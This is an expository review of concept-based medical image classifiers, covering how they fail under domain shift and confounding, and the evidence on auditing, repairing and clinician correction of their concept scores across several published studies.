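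Test-time adaptation changes the network while it is in use, commonly by adjusting a few weights so that predictions on the new images become more confident. This helps if most of those predictions are already right. But if a new scanner causes the network to classify most healthy lungs as diseased, adaptation can make it more confident in those mistakes.

A hospital can also alter its images to resemble the training images. *Deep learning-based unsupervised domain adaptation* applies this approach to prostate MRI with generated images, using data from 5,150 patients at nine centres. However, a generator that learns to imitate images from a site with more disease could add or remove signs of disease when it changes the scanner's style.

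### Confounded collections and rare diseases

Collecting images from more sites doesn't help if each site contributes different diagnoses. Mai and Hall's noise method worked well when both classes came from the same Spanish hospital network. When the COVID-19 images came from one network and the other pneumonia images from another, noise still helped, but a large gap remained between internal and external performance. Pretraining has the same limit. Yang and colleagues compared KnoBo with a transformer pretrained on many medical images, and the transformer still failed on X-rays when they reversed the confounder.

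Even a large public collection from many hospitals can be confounded. The Cancer Genome Atlas is a major source of training slides in pathology, and the hospitals that contributed to it treat different patients. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* examines more than 3,000 patients from the atlas with six kinds of cancer. Survival, mutations and gene activity varied substantially between the hospitals, and networks could identify the hospital even after common forms of colour normalisation and augmentation. A model can therefore appear to predict a mutation by recognising a hospital where that mutation is common. The researchers propose splitting the data so that no hospital supplies both training and validation images. This makes the measured accuracy more reliable, but it doesn't stop the model from learning the shortcut.

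Rare diseases are harder still, because only a few specialist centres may have any cases. If one centre supplies all 40 images of a disease, adding thousands of healthy images from elsewhere makes that centre's signature an even better predictor of the disease. Foundation models reduce the number of labelled cases a developer needs, but the developer still needs some. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* reports that, as the training set shrank, all the models tested lost performance at a similar rate, and that they were limited on tasks with few positive cases.

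Supporters of concept-based models could respond that even if a rare lung disease has only 40 recorded cases, the ground-glass opacity it causes also occurs in common diseases, so developers can train a detector for it on thousands of images from many hospitals. Developers would still need the 40 cases to learn which combination of findings indicates the disease, unless a textbook already describes that combination.

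## The case that concepts help people find and correct the errors

A hospital that buys a classifier usually can't retrain it on images from dozens of other hospitals, and no training set covers every scanner the hospital may later install. Some supporters of concept-based models therefore accept that a concept detector may fail at a new site as often as any other network. They claim only that when the model is wrong, a radiologist may be able to see which finding it misread and correct it, whereas a black-box model shows only a wrong probability.

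On this view, developers can use concepts to look for shortcuts before a model is used on patients and remove the ones they find. Doctors can then correct the remaining mistakes patient by patient. Both steps depend on a person noticing that something is wrong, and the evidence that people do so is weak.

### Auditing a classifier before use

People can use medical concepts to audit a classifier even if it wasn't built to use them. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Three of the researchers had carried out the 2020 study of shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray classifiers.

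For each program, the researchers trained a generative network to redraw a skin image in two versions, one that the program rated benign and one that it rated malignant. The network learned to change only features that moved the program's rating, so any visible difference between the versions was a clue to what the program used. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of images in random order, without knowing which version was which. They described the differences in their own words, so they could report things no checklist of melanoma signs would include.

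The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. The programs also responded to the number of colours in a lesion and, in some cases, to a blue-white veil. But hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint across the whole image affected the ratings too.

The team tested the effect of the pink tint directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. A program called DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign, with its output falling by as much as 0.17, while an app called Scanoma rated them as more malignant. Lighting and camera settings can both produce such a tint, so a new camera could change the programs' diagnoses at a clinic. External validation at a single site would not have explained this as clearly.

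Colour is easy to edit, but the team had no reliable way to add a feature such as an irregular pigment network without altering anything else. The evidence for most features therefore rests on the redrawn images, in which the generative network may have changed several things at once. The malignant versions often had darker background skin, which could reflect a response to skin tone, lighting or both. Agreement with doctors was also a poor guide to accuracy. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which version looked malignant, but other programs were better at recognising melanoma.

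An audit like this takes a great deal of expert time. In 2024, Kim, Gadgil and colleagues presented a way to automate part of it in *Transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model*. Their model, MONET (short for "medical concept retriever"), was trained on 105,550 skin images and the accompanying text from medical articles and textbooks. As *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* explains, the training brings each image's internal representation close to that of its own text. MONET can then score any image for a term such as "ulcer" by comparing the image's representation with the term's, so doctors don't have to label ulcers first.

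An auditor can use such scores to compare groups of images. If "pen marks" scores much higher on the malignant training images than on the benign ones, a classifier trained on them may learn to use pen marks. If it scores higher on the benign lesions that a trained classifier mislabels as malignant than on those it labels correctly, the classifier may already use the marks. Neither pattern proves this, but either one gives the auditor a specific hypothesis to test.

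Dermatologists confirmed that MONET annotates concepts accurately. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review, describes it as better than models trained on expert-labelled images, while the model card reproduced in AlphaNeural's *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)* describes it only as competitive with them. MONET is itself a concept detector, so an unfamiliar camera could cause errors in both MONET and the classifier an auditor is using it to check.

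### Searching a network for unusual behaviour

An auditor who uses MONET still has to think of the right terms. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, begin with the network's own behaviour. They tested their procedure on skin lesions, images from inside the gut, chest X-rays and electrical recordings of the heart. It works roughly as follows:

1. The software measures how much each internal unit contributed to each prediction, and groups images for which the contributions are similar.
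2. A person looks at the unusual groups and decides whether they share a real sign of disease or an artefact, such as a ruler beside the mole.
3. Using some images with the artefact and some without, the software finds the direction h in the network's internal values that separates them. It then gives every other image x the score s = h · a(x), where a(x) is the list of internal values for that image.
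4. The person checks the highest-scoring images and corrects their labels, and the software recalculates the direction.

Melanoma images with rulers formed a clear group when compared by internal contributions but were scattered when compared by ordinary heatmaps, probably because a ruler can appear anywhere in the picture. The scores also revealed rulers and pacemakers missing from the existing labels, so the procedure can reduce the labelling needed for a later repair.

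However, it can miss the shortcuts that a network uses most. Pahde and colleagues trained a network on gut images after adding a timestamp to many of those that showed disease. The timestamp didn't clearly stand out as unusual, because the network routinely relied on it. A second method, which sorts predictions into a few typical patterns, can help here. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the artefacts, whereas a hospital auditor wouldn't.

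### Shortcuts that explanations don't reveal

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether three kinds of explanation, one of them based on concepts, would reveal an artefact to an auditor who didn't know what to look for. They planted artefacts in several collections of images, including X-rays of hands and knees, and trained networks that demonstrably relied on them. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The methods that highlight parts of an image also raised false alarms about networks that hadn't learned to rely on the artefact.

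DeGrave and colleagues agree that attempts to explain medical classifiers often miss severe faults. Their audit improved on heatmaps by having experts describe the differences and by testing one finding with edited images. But the audit still depended on what two dermatologists could see and describe, and the experiments with shuffled X-ray pixels showed that a network can use patterns people can't see.

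A concept bottleneck avoids one weakness of these methods, because it computes the diagnosis from the scores it displays. But if a detector has learned to recognize a hospital's marker, its score still appears under the name "opacity", with a sensible positive weight. An auditor would have to compare the scores with the images to notice the error.

Showing where each score came from would make that comparison easier. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) present a model that divides an image into regions, scores the concepts in each region and adds up the contributions to get the prediction. With a medical version, an auditor could see that the evidence for opacity came from the corner of the X-ray. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the model was 72.0 per cent accurate on the worst group of images, compared with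 65.1 per cent for an earlier concept-based model. Some training methods that give no such explanation were more accurate than both, and the team tested no medical images.

### Deleting a concept

Once an audit has found an unwanted concept, the quickest repair is to set its weight in the label head to zero. This can ruin the model, because training chose the other weights and the constant to work alongside the deleted one. Suppose a model calls a bird a waterbird if

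4 × beach + 1 × hooked beak − 2

is above zero, where both scores run from 0 to 1. A bird with a hooked beak on a beach scores 3. If someone deletes "beach", the highest possible score is −1, and the model never predicts a waterbird again.

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, found something similar with real models. They used Waterbirds, whose training images show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, while its test images include every combination. A linear bottleneck was 67.8 per cent accurate on the test set. When the team deleted the background concepts, accuracy fell to 50.0 per cent, which is no better than guessing between two classes. When they instead fitted a new label head to the bird concepts alone, accuracy rose to 71.6 per cent. The bird concepts therefore contained useful information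 that the old weights barely used.

Bénard and colleagues describe the damaged model as a trivial predictor with no useful signal left. Their results for separate groups of birds don't fit that description, because the model got every bird right in its usual habitat and every bird wrong elsewhere, as a model that perfectly recognised the background would. The overall accuracy of 50 per cent fits either account, so the exact failure is unclear.

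Their results on everyday photographs are easier to interpret. The training photographs of beds mostly contained cats, and the test photographs of beds contained dogs. Deleting the concept "cat" lowered a linear model's accuracy on beds from 78 per cent to zero, while a model that replaces each linear weight with a curve fell only from 87 to 82 per cent. But on the bird images, deleting the background concepts lowered the curved model's overall accuracy from 70.4 to 61.4 per cent.

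### Retraining after deletion

A model retrained on the same images can relearn a misleading pattern, because those images still contain it. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) reports that after concepts such as "beach" and "sea" were deleted, ordinary retraining gave heavy weights to "water" and "bamboo".

Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training set. It first scores every training image for those concepts. It then makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the diagnoses or species labels, which breaks their link with the unwanted concepts. A small classifier learns to tell shuffled cases from real ones, and each image gets the weight

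u = η / (1 − η),

where η is the classifier's probability that the image's combination of label and concept scores came from the shuffled copy.

Suppose half the training birds are waterbirds, half the backgrounds are water, and 95 per cent of the birds have the matching background. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5 per cent of the real data but 25 per cent of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of 10. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5 per cent of the real data and 25 per cent of the shuffled data, so each gets about 0.53. With these weights, the background no longer helps predict the species. CBDebug also pastes or blends unwanted backgrounds into some of the images with low weights, so that training doesn't depend too much on a few rare images.

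Six people each reviewed the concepts used by two kinds of model on two image datasets and marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant. The models were a prototype model, which uses example patches, and a post-hoc concept bottleneck. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst-performing group of images.

| Repair | Prototype model, birds | Post-hoc bottleneck, birds | Prototype model, everyday photographs | Post-hoc bottleneck, everyday photographs |
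|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 25.8 | 52.4 | 84.5 |
| Deletion only | 74.4 | 13.9 | 55.0 | 73.9 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 33.2 | 53.3 | 84.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 51.9 | 57.3 | 89.3 |

CBDebug did best of these in every column. Deletion alone helped the prototype model slightly and harmed the post-hoc bottleneck, perhaps because the bottleneck had only 10 to 30 concepts, while the prototype model had 100 to 200. The largest gain, from 25.8 to 51.9 per cent, is the least certain, because the standard deviation across the six sessions was 16.2 points.

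The results were much less encouraging in the one medical test, in which Enouen and Galhotra used a language model instead of human reviewers to mark unwanted concepts in a skin-lesion classifier. The classifier's AUC was 0.393 before the repair, which is worse than guessing, and 0.580 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 0.116 across three training runs. The repair probably weakened the shortcut, but the repaired model could hardly tell malignant lesions from benign ones. CBDebug also needs a concept that tracks the shortcut. If no concept on the list responds to a hospital's marker, a reviewer has nothing to delete and the software has no scores for calculating the weights.

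Developers can also repair a black-box network this way. Pahde and colleagues suppressed the internal direction that they had linked to an artefact, but only in images that seemed to contain it. They then tested the repaired networks on clean images and on images with the artefact added, regardless of diagnosis. With the artefact, accuracy fell from 97 to 92 per cent on the gut images and from 81 to 76 per cent on the chest X-rays, so those networks were fairly robust. On skin lesions it fell from 87 to 60 per cent, so the artefact, a black circle around the picture like the edge of a microscope's view, still caused many errors. Suppressing a direction can also remove real signs of disease that the network represents in a similar way.

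### A repair tested on ovarian ultrasound

In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) tried a different repair on ovarian ultrasound images from the Mayo Clinic and on chest X-rays. They froze an existing network and translated its internal values into those of BioMedCLIP, a medical vision-language model. This gave them scores for 34 ultrasound findings, such as solid components and fluid in the abdomen, and for 10 X-ray findings. A linear label head then made the diagnosis from these scores.

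For each mistake the model made on held-out images, the software then ranked the concepts by how strongly they affected the score for the right diagnosis. It set the top concept to 0 or 1, then tried combinations of the top two, the top three and so on, until the diagnosis became correct. The team added the altered concept scores and the right diagnosis to the data for retraining the label head.

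| Test | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, familiar source | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| Ultrasound, shifted set | 74.0% | 75.3% | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| Chest X-rays | 57.0% | 59.0% | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The gain on the shifted ultrasound images is about eight of the 644 cases, and the AUC didn't change. The original black-box ensemble was 89 per cent accurate on the familiar images and 73 per cent on the shifted ones. Changing to a concept-based model therefore lowered accuracy on the familiar images by four percentage points, and the repair did not reverse any of that loss.

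The small gains are unsurprising because the repair never changes the concept detector. If an unfamiliar ultrasound machine causes the detector to miss solid components, a new label head still receives the wrong score. The search also accepts any change to the scores that produces the right diagnosis, whether or not the patient has the finding. It might correct a missed cancer by raising the score for fluid that isn't in the image, and the label head would then be trained on that false score. Clinical experts helped choose the concepts and checked some of the corrections, but the published procedure doesn't require each altered score to match the image.

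### Correcting one patient's findings

A doctor who sees a wrong concept score can correct it without waiting for the model to be fixed. This should be especially useful under domain shift, since an experienced radiologist can often read a noisy X-ray that confuses the detector. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that such corrections work much less well in many of the newer concept-based models.

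The trouble comes from the side channels that make these models more accurate when the concept list is incomplete. In a concept embedding model, or CEM, each finding has a list of numbers instead of a single score. The network computes one list, c⁺, for the case that the finding is present, and another, c⁻, for the case that it is absent. It passes the label head a mixture,

ĉ = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻,

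where p is the estimated probability that the finding is present. If a doctor confirms the finding, p becomes 1 and the label head receives c⁺.

But the network also computed c⁺ from the image. When the image is familiar, c⁺ can carry useful information that the concept list omits, but a noisy image or one from an unfamiliar scanner can give c⁺ values unlike any the label head was trained on. The doctor's correction changes p but not these values. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this problem leakage poisoning, and it can persist even after someone has corrected every concept.

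A plain bottleneck doesn't have this problem, because a corrected score becomes exactly 1 or 0, whatever the image looks like. Once a doctor has corrected all the scores, the label head receives only correct values, and it is as accurate on shifted images as on familiar ones. However, a plain bottleneck can't use anything missing from its list of concepts. With only a quarter of the bird attributes, it identified 56.5 per cent of ordinary bird photographs correctly before any corrections, compared with 74.4 per cent for a CEM.

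The team's own model, MixCEM, tries to keep the extra information on familiar images and discard it on unfamiliar ones. It splits each list into a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a part r(x) that depends on the image x:

c⁺ = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × r(x).

H(p) is the entropy of the detector's probability, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1. At p = 0.5, H is 1 and the image-dependent part disappears. At p = 0.9, H is about 0.47, so about 53 per cent of that part remains. At p = 0.99, about 92 per cent remains. During training, MixCEM also drops the image-dependent parts at random and adds a penalty for errors made with the fixed parts and the true concepts alone. Both steps train the label head to predict without the image-dependent parts.

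On ordinary bird photographs with the short concept list, MixCEM was 74.5 per cent accurate, about the same as the CEM. With 5 per cent of the pixels corrupted, and before any corrections, MixCEM's accuracy fell to 29.7 per cent and the CEM's to 24.1 per cent. Both are too low to be useful on their own, but corrections helped MixCEM more. On noisy animal photographs with an incomplete concept list, MixCEM's advantage after corrections reached about 48 per cent over the CEM and 41 per cent over a version of the CEM trained to make better use of corrections.

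MixCEM also did better when bird species and backgrounds matched in training but not in the test. When the concept list was incomplete and every listed concept was corrected, it was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than the improved CEM.

The method works only if an unfamiliar image makes the detector less certain. Noise did this in the experiments, but a shortcut may make the detector more certain. If the opacity detector has learned to recognise a metal marker, it may give an X-ray with the marker a 0.99 probability of opacity, and nearly all the side information then reaches the label head. Even with corrections, MixCEM didn't always regain its normal accuracy on shifted images. The main experiments used images of birds, animals, faces and everyday objects. Corrections came from the recorded labels rather than a human expert, so no wrong score was overlooked.

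### Whether doctors notice wrong advice

Experiments with doctors suggest that explanations do little to protect them from a faulty model. The largest test of a model with deliberate shortcuts is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from an ordinary model and others from a systematically biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because the patient was at least 80. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to see heatmaps with the predictions.

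| AI help | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no heatmap | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model (margin of error −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little or not at all. Most of the harm remained. Heatmaps don't name findings, so this is only indirect evidence about concepts.

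Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation in *Care to Explain?*, a study of 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, who read chest X-rays with AI advice. One kind highlighted part of the X-ray, and the other showed similar images from earlier patients, much as a prototype model would. When the advice was correct, the physicians were right in 92.8 per cent of cases with highlighting and 85.3 per cent with similar images. When the advice was wrong, they were right in only 23.6 and 26.1 per cent respectively. The cases with wrong advice may have been harder, so the advice may not explain the whole difference. But with either kind of explanation, the physicians failed to reach the right answer in most cases where the advice was wrong.

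Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a concept-based model in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Their program named the features behind each diagnosis in dermatologists' terms and marked where they appeared. In a study with 116 clinicians, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 66.2 per cent without AI, 72.3 per cent with the program's diagnosis alone and 73.2 per cent with both the diagnosis and the explanations. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. Yet the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their decisions by about 12 per cent and their trust in the program by about 18 per cent.

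More trust is welcome if the program is right, but at a new hospital it could make doctors less likely to question a wrong answer. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* cites research in which people generally preferred concept-based explanations to heatmaps or example images, but people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them find errors.

None of these three experiments let participants change a concept score and see the diagnosis update. A doctor who has to confirm each finding might look at the image more carefully than one who only reads an explanation. A fair test would give doctors X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital and a model that had made known mistakes on some of the findings. One group would see only the diagnosis, another would see the concept scores, and a third could correct them. The researchers could then count how many wrong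 scores the doctors noticed, how many correct ones they changed by mistake, and how long they took.

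## Do concepts hold up better than diagnoses at real new sites?

If findings carry over to new hospitals better than diagnoses do, a model's concept scores should lose less accuracy at a new site than a black-box network's diagnoses. Testing this requires measuring, at both the old and new sites, how well the model recognises the findings, how well it makes the diagnosis, and how well a comparable black-box network makes the same diagnosis. KnoBo's large gains don't show whether this holds at real new sites, because they come from test sets in which researchers had reversed a confounder. Several other teams have tested concept-based models on ordinary images from another institution, device or laboratory, but most made only one or two of these three measurements.

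### A mammography model at two outside sites

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, made all three. They tested IAIA-BL, a model from Duke University that judges whether a breast mass is malignant from the appearance of its edge, or margin. It is both a prototype model and a concept bottleneck. Someone first has to locate the mass and crop the mammogram around it. The model then compares parts of the cropped image with parts of masses it learned in training, and uses the similarities to score three kinds of margin:

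- A circumscribed margin is sharply outlined and usually benign.
- An indistinct margin is blurred and moderately suspicious.
- A spiculated margin has spikes radiating from it and often means invasive cancer.

The probability of malignancy depends only on these three scores:

p = σ(w₁ × circumscribed + w₂ × indistinct + w₃ × spiculated + b),

where σ is the logistic function. Training gave w₁ a negative value, w₂ a moderately positive one and w₃ a high one, in line with medical knowledge.

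The developers of IAIA-BL also tried to keep the model from using the surrounding tissue. A radiologist outlined the relevant pixels in 15 of the 516 training images, and training penalised the model for finding similarities outside the outline. Moffett and colleagues compared IAIA-BL with ProtoPNet, an older prototype model without this penalty, and with VGG16, an ordinary black-box network. All three models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same Duke images.

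The test sets contained 78 images from Duke, 103 from Emory University and 425 from iCAD, a company that sells software for reading mammograms. The table gives the AUCs. For margins at Duke and Emory, each figure is an average over the three types. iCAD had recorded only whether a margin was spiculated, so its margin figures cover only that type.

| Model | Margins, Duke | Margins, Emory | Margins, iCAD | Malignancy, Duke | Malignancy, Emory |
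|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

(The paper also prints 0.84 as IAIA-BL's malignancy AUC at Emory, but only 0.74 fits the average drop of 0.12 that it reports for the three models.)

IAIA-BL lost much more accuracy on the concept than on the diagnosis, and VGG16 lost slightly less than IAIA-BL on both. The differences between the models are well within the statistical uncertainty. At Emory, for example, the confidence interval for IAIA-BL's margin AUC runs from 0.51 to 0.75, and only 27 of the 103 images showed cancer. But the drop in IAIA-BL's margin AUC from 0.95 is far too large to be due to chance, and there is no sign in these results that the concept-based design reduced it.

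At Emory, IAIA-BL's AUC was 0.73 for spiculated margins, 0.66 for circumscribed ones and 0.50, no better than guessing, for indistinct ones. Its malignancy AUC may have held up better than its average margin AUC because spiculated margins have the largest weight in the diagnosis and mistakes about indistinct margins matter less. Another possible reason is concept leakage in the margin scores.

The decision thresholds did not transfer well either. For each model, the team chose the highest threshold that missed fewer than one in five cancers at Duke. At Emory, IAIA-BL and VGG16 both detected 26 of the 27 cancers at these thresholds, but IAIA-BL also flagged 65 of the 76 benign images, while VGG16 flagged 43. At iCAD, IAIA-BL detected 89 per cent of the cancers and VGG16 70 per cent. This is weak evidence of an advantage for IAIA-BL, because only two of iCAD's 449 masses were benign. That is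 too few to measure false alarms, and a model that flagged nearly everything would do very well there.

### Looking at the right place and misreading it

IAIA-BL did keep its high activation precision at new sites. Moffett and colleagues measured this as the share of a model's strongest responses that fall inside the box a radiologist drew around the mass. IAIA-BL scored 0.94 at Duke, 1.00 at Emory and 0.92 at iCAD, while ProtoPNet scored 0.56, 0.77 and 0.55. For VGG16 the team had to use heatmaps, and the better of two methods scored 0.70, 0.83 and 0.43. Emory's radiologists drew looser boxes, which probably raised every model's score there.

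The team concludes that the surrounding tissue did not cause IAIA-BL's failure, and that relying on the right part of an image isn't enough to make a model robust. The second conclusion is well supported, and it matters to the debate because supporters of concept-based models often expect it to be enough. The first conclusion needs a qualification, because a model can respond only to the mass and still depend on the scanner's contrast and sharpness. Four in five of the Duke test images came from General Electric machines, while all of Emory's came from Hologic machines, and Emory had already processed its images with proprietary software.

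A map of the model's responses would therefore have reassured a radiologist at Emory without helping them. It would have shown the model comparing the edge of the mass with its prototypes, as intended, even when the model got the margin wrong.

### How much of the drop comes from the labels

The margin results rely on less certain labels than the malignancy results. A biopsy confirmed every diagnosis, but radiologists have to judge whether a margin is indistinct, and they disagree moderately often. A single radiologist labelled all the Duke images, so the model was trained and tested there on the same person's judgement. Several radiologists labelled the images at each of the other sites. Those at Emory did so during routine screening, and those at iCAD chose only between spiculated and not spiculated. IAIA-BL was trained on only three of the five margin types in the standard vocabulary,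 so some of the masses iCAD labelled not spiculated may have had margins of a type it was never trained on.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a model's true AUC is A, half the masses are spiculated, and the new site's labels differ at random from the Duke radiologist's in a share e of cases. The measured AUC is then

A × (1 − 2e) + e.

With A = 0.95 and e = 0.2, the measured AUC is 0.77, although the model reads the images as well as before. Disagreement on about 28 per cent of the masses would produce the 0.70 measured at iCAD. Real disagreements are more common on borderline masses, which the model probably scores near the middle, so they would lower the AUC by less than calculated here.

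Labelling could thus explain a good part of the drop, but it can't explain the lower malignancy AUCs at Emory, so Moffett and colleagues regard the malignancy results as the more reliable of the two. Labelling is also only a partial defence of concepts. If radiologists at two hospitals disagree about which margins are indistinct, the finding means something slightly different at each, and the model learned the rule connecting it to cancer from only one hospital's version.

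This problem would largely disappear if the same people labeled the findings from every source. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a much larger study that took this approach. Its developers trained a model on 2,354 cases from five datasets and set aside 14 others, with 6,741 cases, for external validation. Pathology confirmed which masses were malignant. Most of the public datasets lacked complete descriptions of the masses, so one radiologist added them and a senior colleague reviewed the unclear cases. With labels like these, a drop in concept accuracy at a new site is more likely to come from the images or the patients than from a change of annotator.

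### Findings that change colour with the stain

Some concepts depend on how a laboratory prepares its samples. Pathologists identify types of white blood cell partly by colour, which depends on the stain. The cytoplasm, or body of the cell, is mostly bluish in PBC, a large public collection of cell images, but often pink in RaabinWBC, another collection. A detector for "blue cytoplasm" can therefore report the colour correctly and still lead the label head to predict the wrong cell type. In Castro and colleagues' terms, such a concept belongs partly to the image and only partly to the patient's anatomy, so it is less stable than supporters expect clinical findings to be.

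Two studies trained bottlenecks on PBC and tested them on RaabinWBC and a third collection, Scirep, which also used different stains and devices. Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to improve the label head. They asked a pathologist to rank the importance of 11 concepts for each of five cell types. Red granules, for example, are the main sign of an eosinophil, while the shape of the cell hardly matters. During training, the team measured the importance of a concept to the model as

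|p(cell type) − p(cell type without that concept)|,

where "without" means setting the concept's scores to zero. An added loss term pushed this difference towards 1 for concepts that the pathologist ranked high and towards 0 for those ranked low.

On new PBC images, the bottlenecks had F1 scores above 99 per cent with or without this guidance. The table gives their F1 scores on the other two collections for one version of the model. In the middle row, random interference replaced the pathologist's ranks, to check that the gain didn't come simply from removing concepts during training.

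| Training | Scirep | RaabinWBC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 66.3 | 54.5 |
| Random guidance | 67.4 | 52.7 |
| Pathologist's guidance | 70.5 | 58.4 |

The guidance seems to help by about four points, though the margins of error are 3 to 6 points and overlap. Changing laboratories causes a loss roughly ten times as large. Even with clinically sensible concepts and weights, a bottleneck model that was almost perfect before the change misclassified a large share of the cells after it.

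The results were similar on skin images. Pang and colleagues trained on Fitzpatrick17k photographs, using 22 concepts, and tested on Diverse Dermatology Images, which has a wider range of skin tones and more unusual diseases. With a linear label head and a VGG16 detector, the F1 score was 77.1 per cent on Fitzpatrick17k and 60.1 per cent on Diverse Dermatology Images, compared with 76.6 and 58.9 without the guidance. Gao and colleagues' rule-based model lost less between the same two collections, 12.5 points. Pang and colleagues didn't include a black-box network or score the concepts on the outside images, so their study can't show whether the concepts or the diagnoses held up better.

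The gain from clinical guidance has also proved hard to reproduce. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* applies the same method to two networks and three outside collections. The F1 score fell in four of the six comparisons, stayed the same in one and rose in one. In the worst case, a ResNet34 network on RaabinWBC, it fell from 27.1 to 10.2 per cent. The study gives no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

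### Correcting shifted scores without retraining

The same study proposes a cheap repair that leaves both the detector and the label head as they are. It works in four steps:

1. Before the model leaves its training site, the software records the mean and standard deviation of every concept score for each diagnosis.
2. The new site supplies a few images, such as four per diagnosis, with the diagnoses but no concept labels.
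3. For each diagnosis, the software combines the recorded mean with the new scores. If their standard deviation is at least 1.4 times the original one (1.1 times for blood cells), it marks the concept as confused.
4. A concept that is confused for more than half of the diagnoses gets a score of zero from then on. The software doubles the scores of other confused concepts if they are normally active for the diagnosis in question.

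Suppose a concept's scores for one diagnosis had a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 at the training site, and four new images score 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. The standard deviation of these four scores and the training mean is about 0.22. This is above the threshold of 0.14, so the software marks the concept.

With a VGG16 detector and four skin images per diagnosis, the repair raised accuracy on Diverse Dermatology Images from 65.7 to 70.3 per cent and the F1 score from 58.7 to 60.5. Fine-tuning on eight images per diagnosis did about as well on that dataset but lowered accuracy on the original collection by 14 points. Both methods were less accurate than calling every lesion benign, which would be correct about 74 per cent of the time.

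On blood cells, fine-tuning worked much better than the repair, although the paper describes them as comparable. On RaabinWBC, with four images per cell type, the repair raised the F1 score from 50.1 to 51.6 per cent, while fine-tuning raised it to 78.3 per cent. With the ResNet34 network, the repair raised it from 27.1 to 35.9 per cent and fine-tuning to 72.6 per cent. Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on the original PBC images, from 99.7 to 96.2 per cent with VGG16 and from 99.8 to 63.0 per cent with ResNet34. This loss wouldn't matter to a laboratory that uses the model only on its own slides.

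Fine-tuning on as few as 20 labelled cells therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, but turning individual concepts up or down did not. This suggests that the new stain had disrupted the detector itself, though fine-tuning can also change the label head. Because fine-tuning used only diagnosis labels, the resulting concept scores may no longer match their names. Nobody measured concept accuracy before or after fine-tuning.

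### A lung model that barely uses its concepts

If a model includes concepts but makes its diagnosis mostly without them, an external test reveals little about the concepts. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to classify small growths in the lung on CT scans. The model scores eight properties that radiologists use, including spiculation and calcification, but a second path connects the image features directly to the diagnosis.

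The model had an AUC of 0.944 on new patients from LIDC-IDRI, the collection it was trained on, and 0.787 on LNDb, an independent collection with 536 nodules from 194 scans. At the threshold chosen beforehand, sensitivity fell from 87.2 to 63.5 per cent and specificity from 87.4 to 83.1 per cent. The labels in both collections were radiologists' ratings of how malignant a nodule looked, not biopsy results. Of the 27 nodules labelled malignant that the model missed in LNDb, 24 had the lowest rating that still counted as malignant, and 20 had been rated by only one radiologist. Differences in how radiologists rate nodules could again explain part of the drop.

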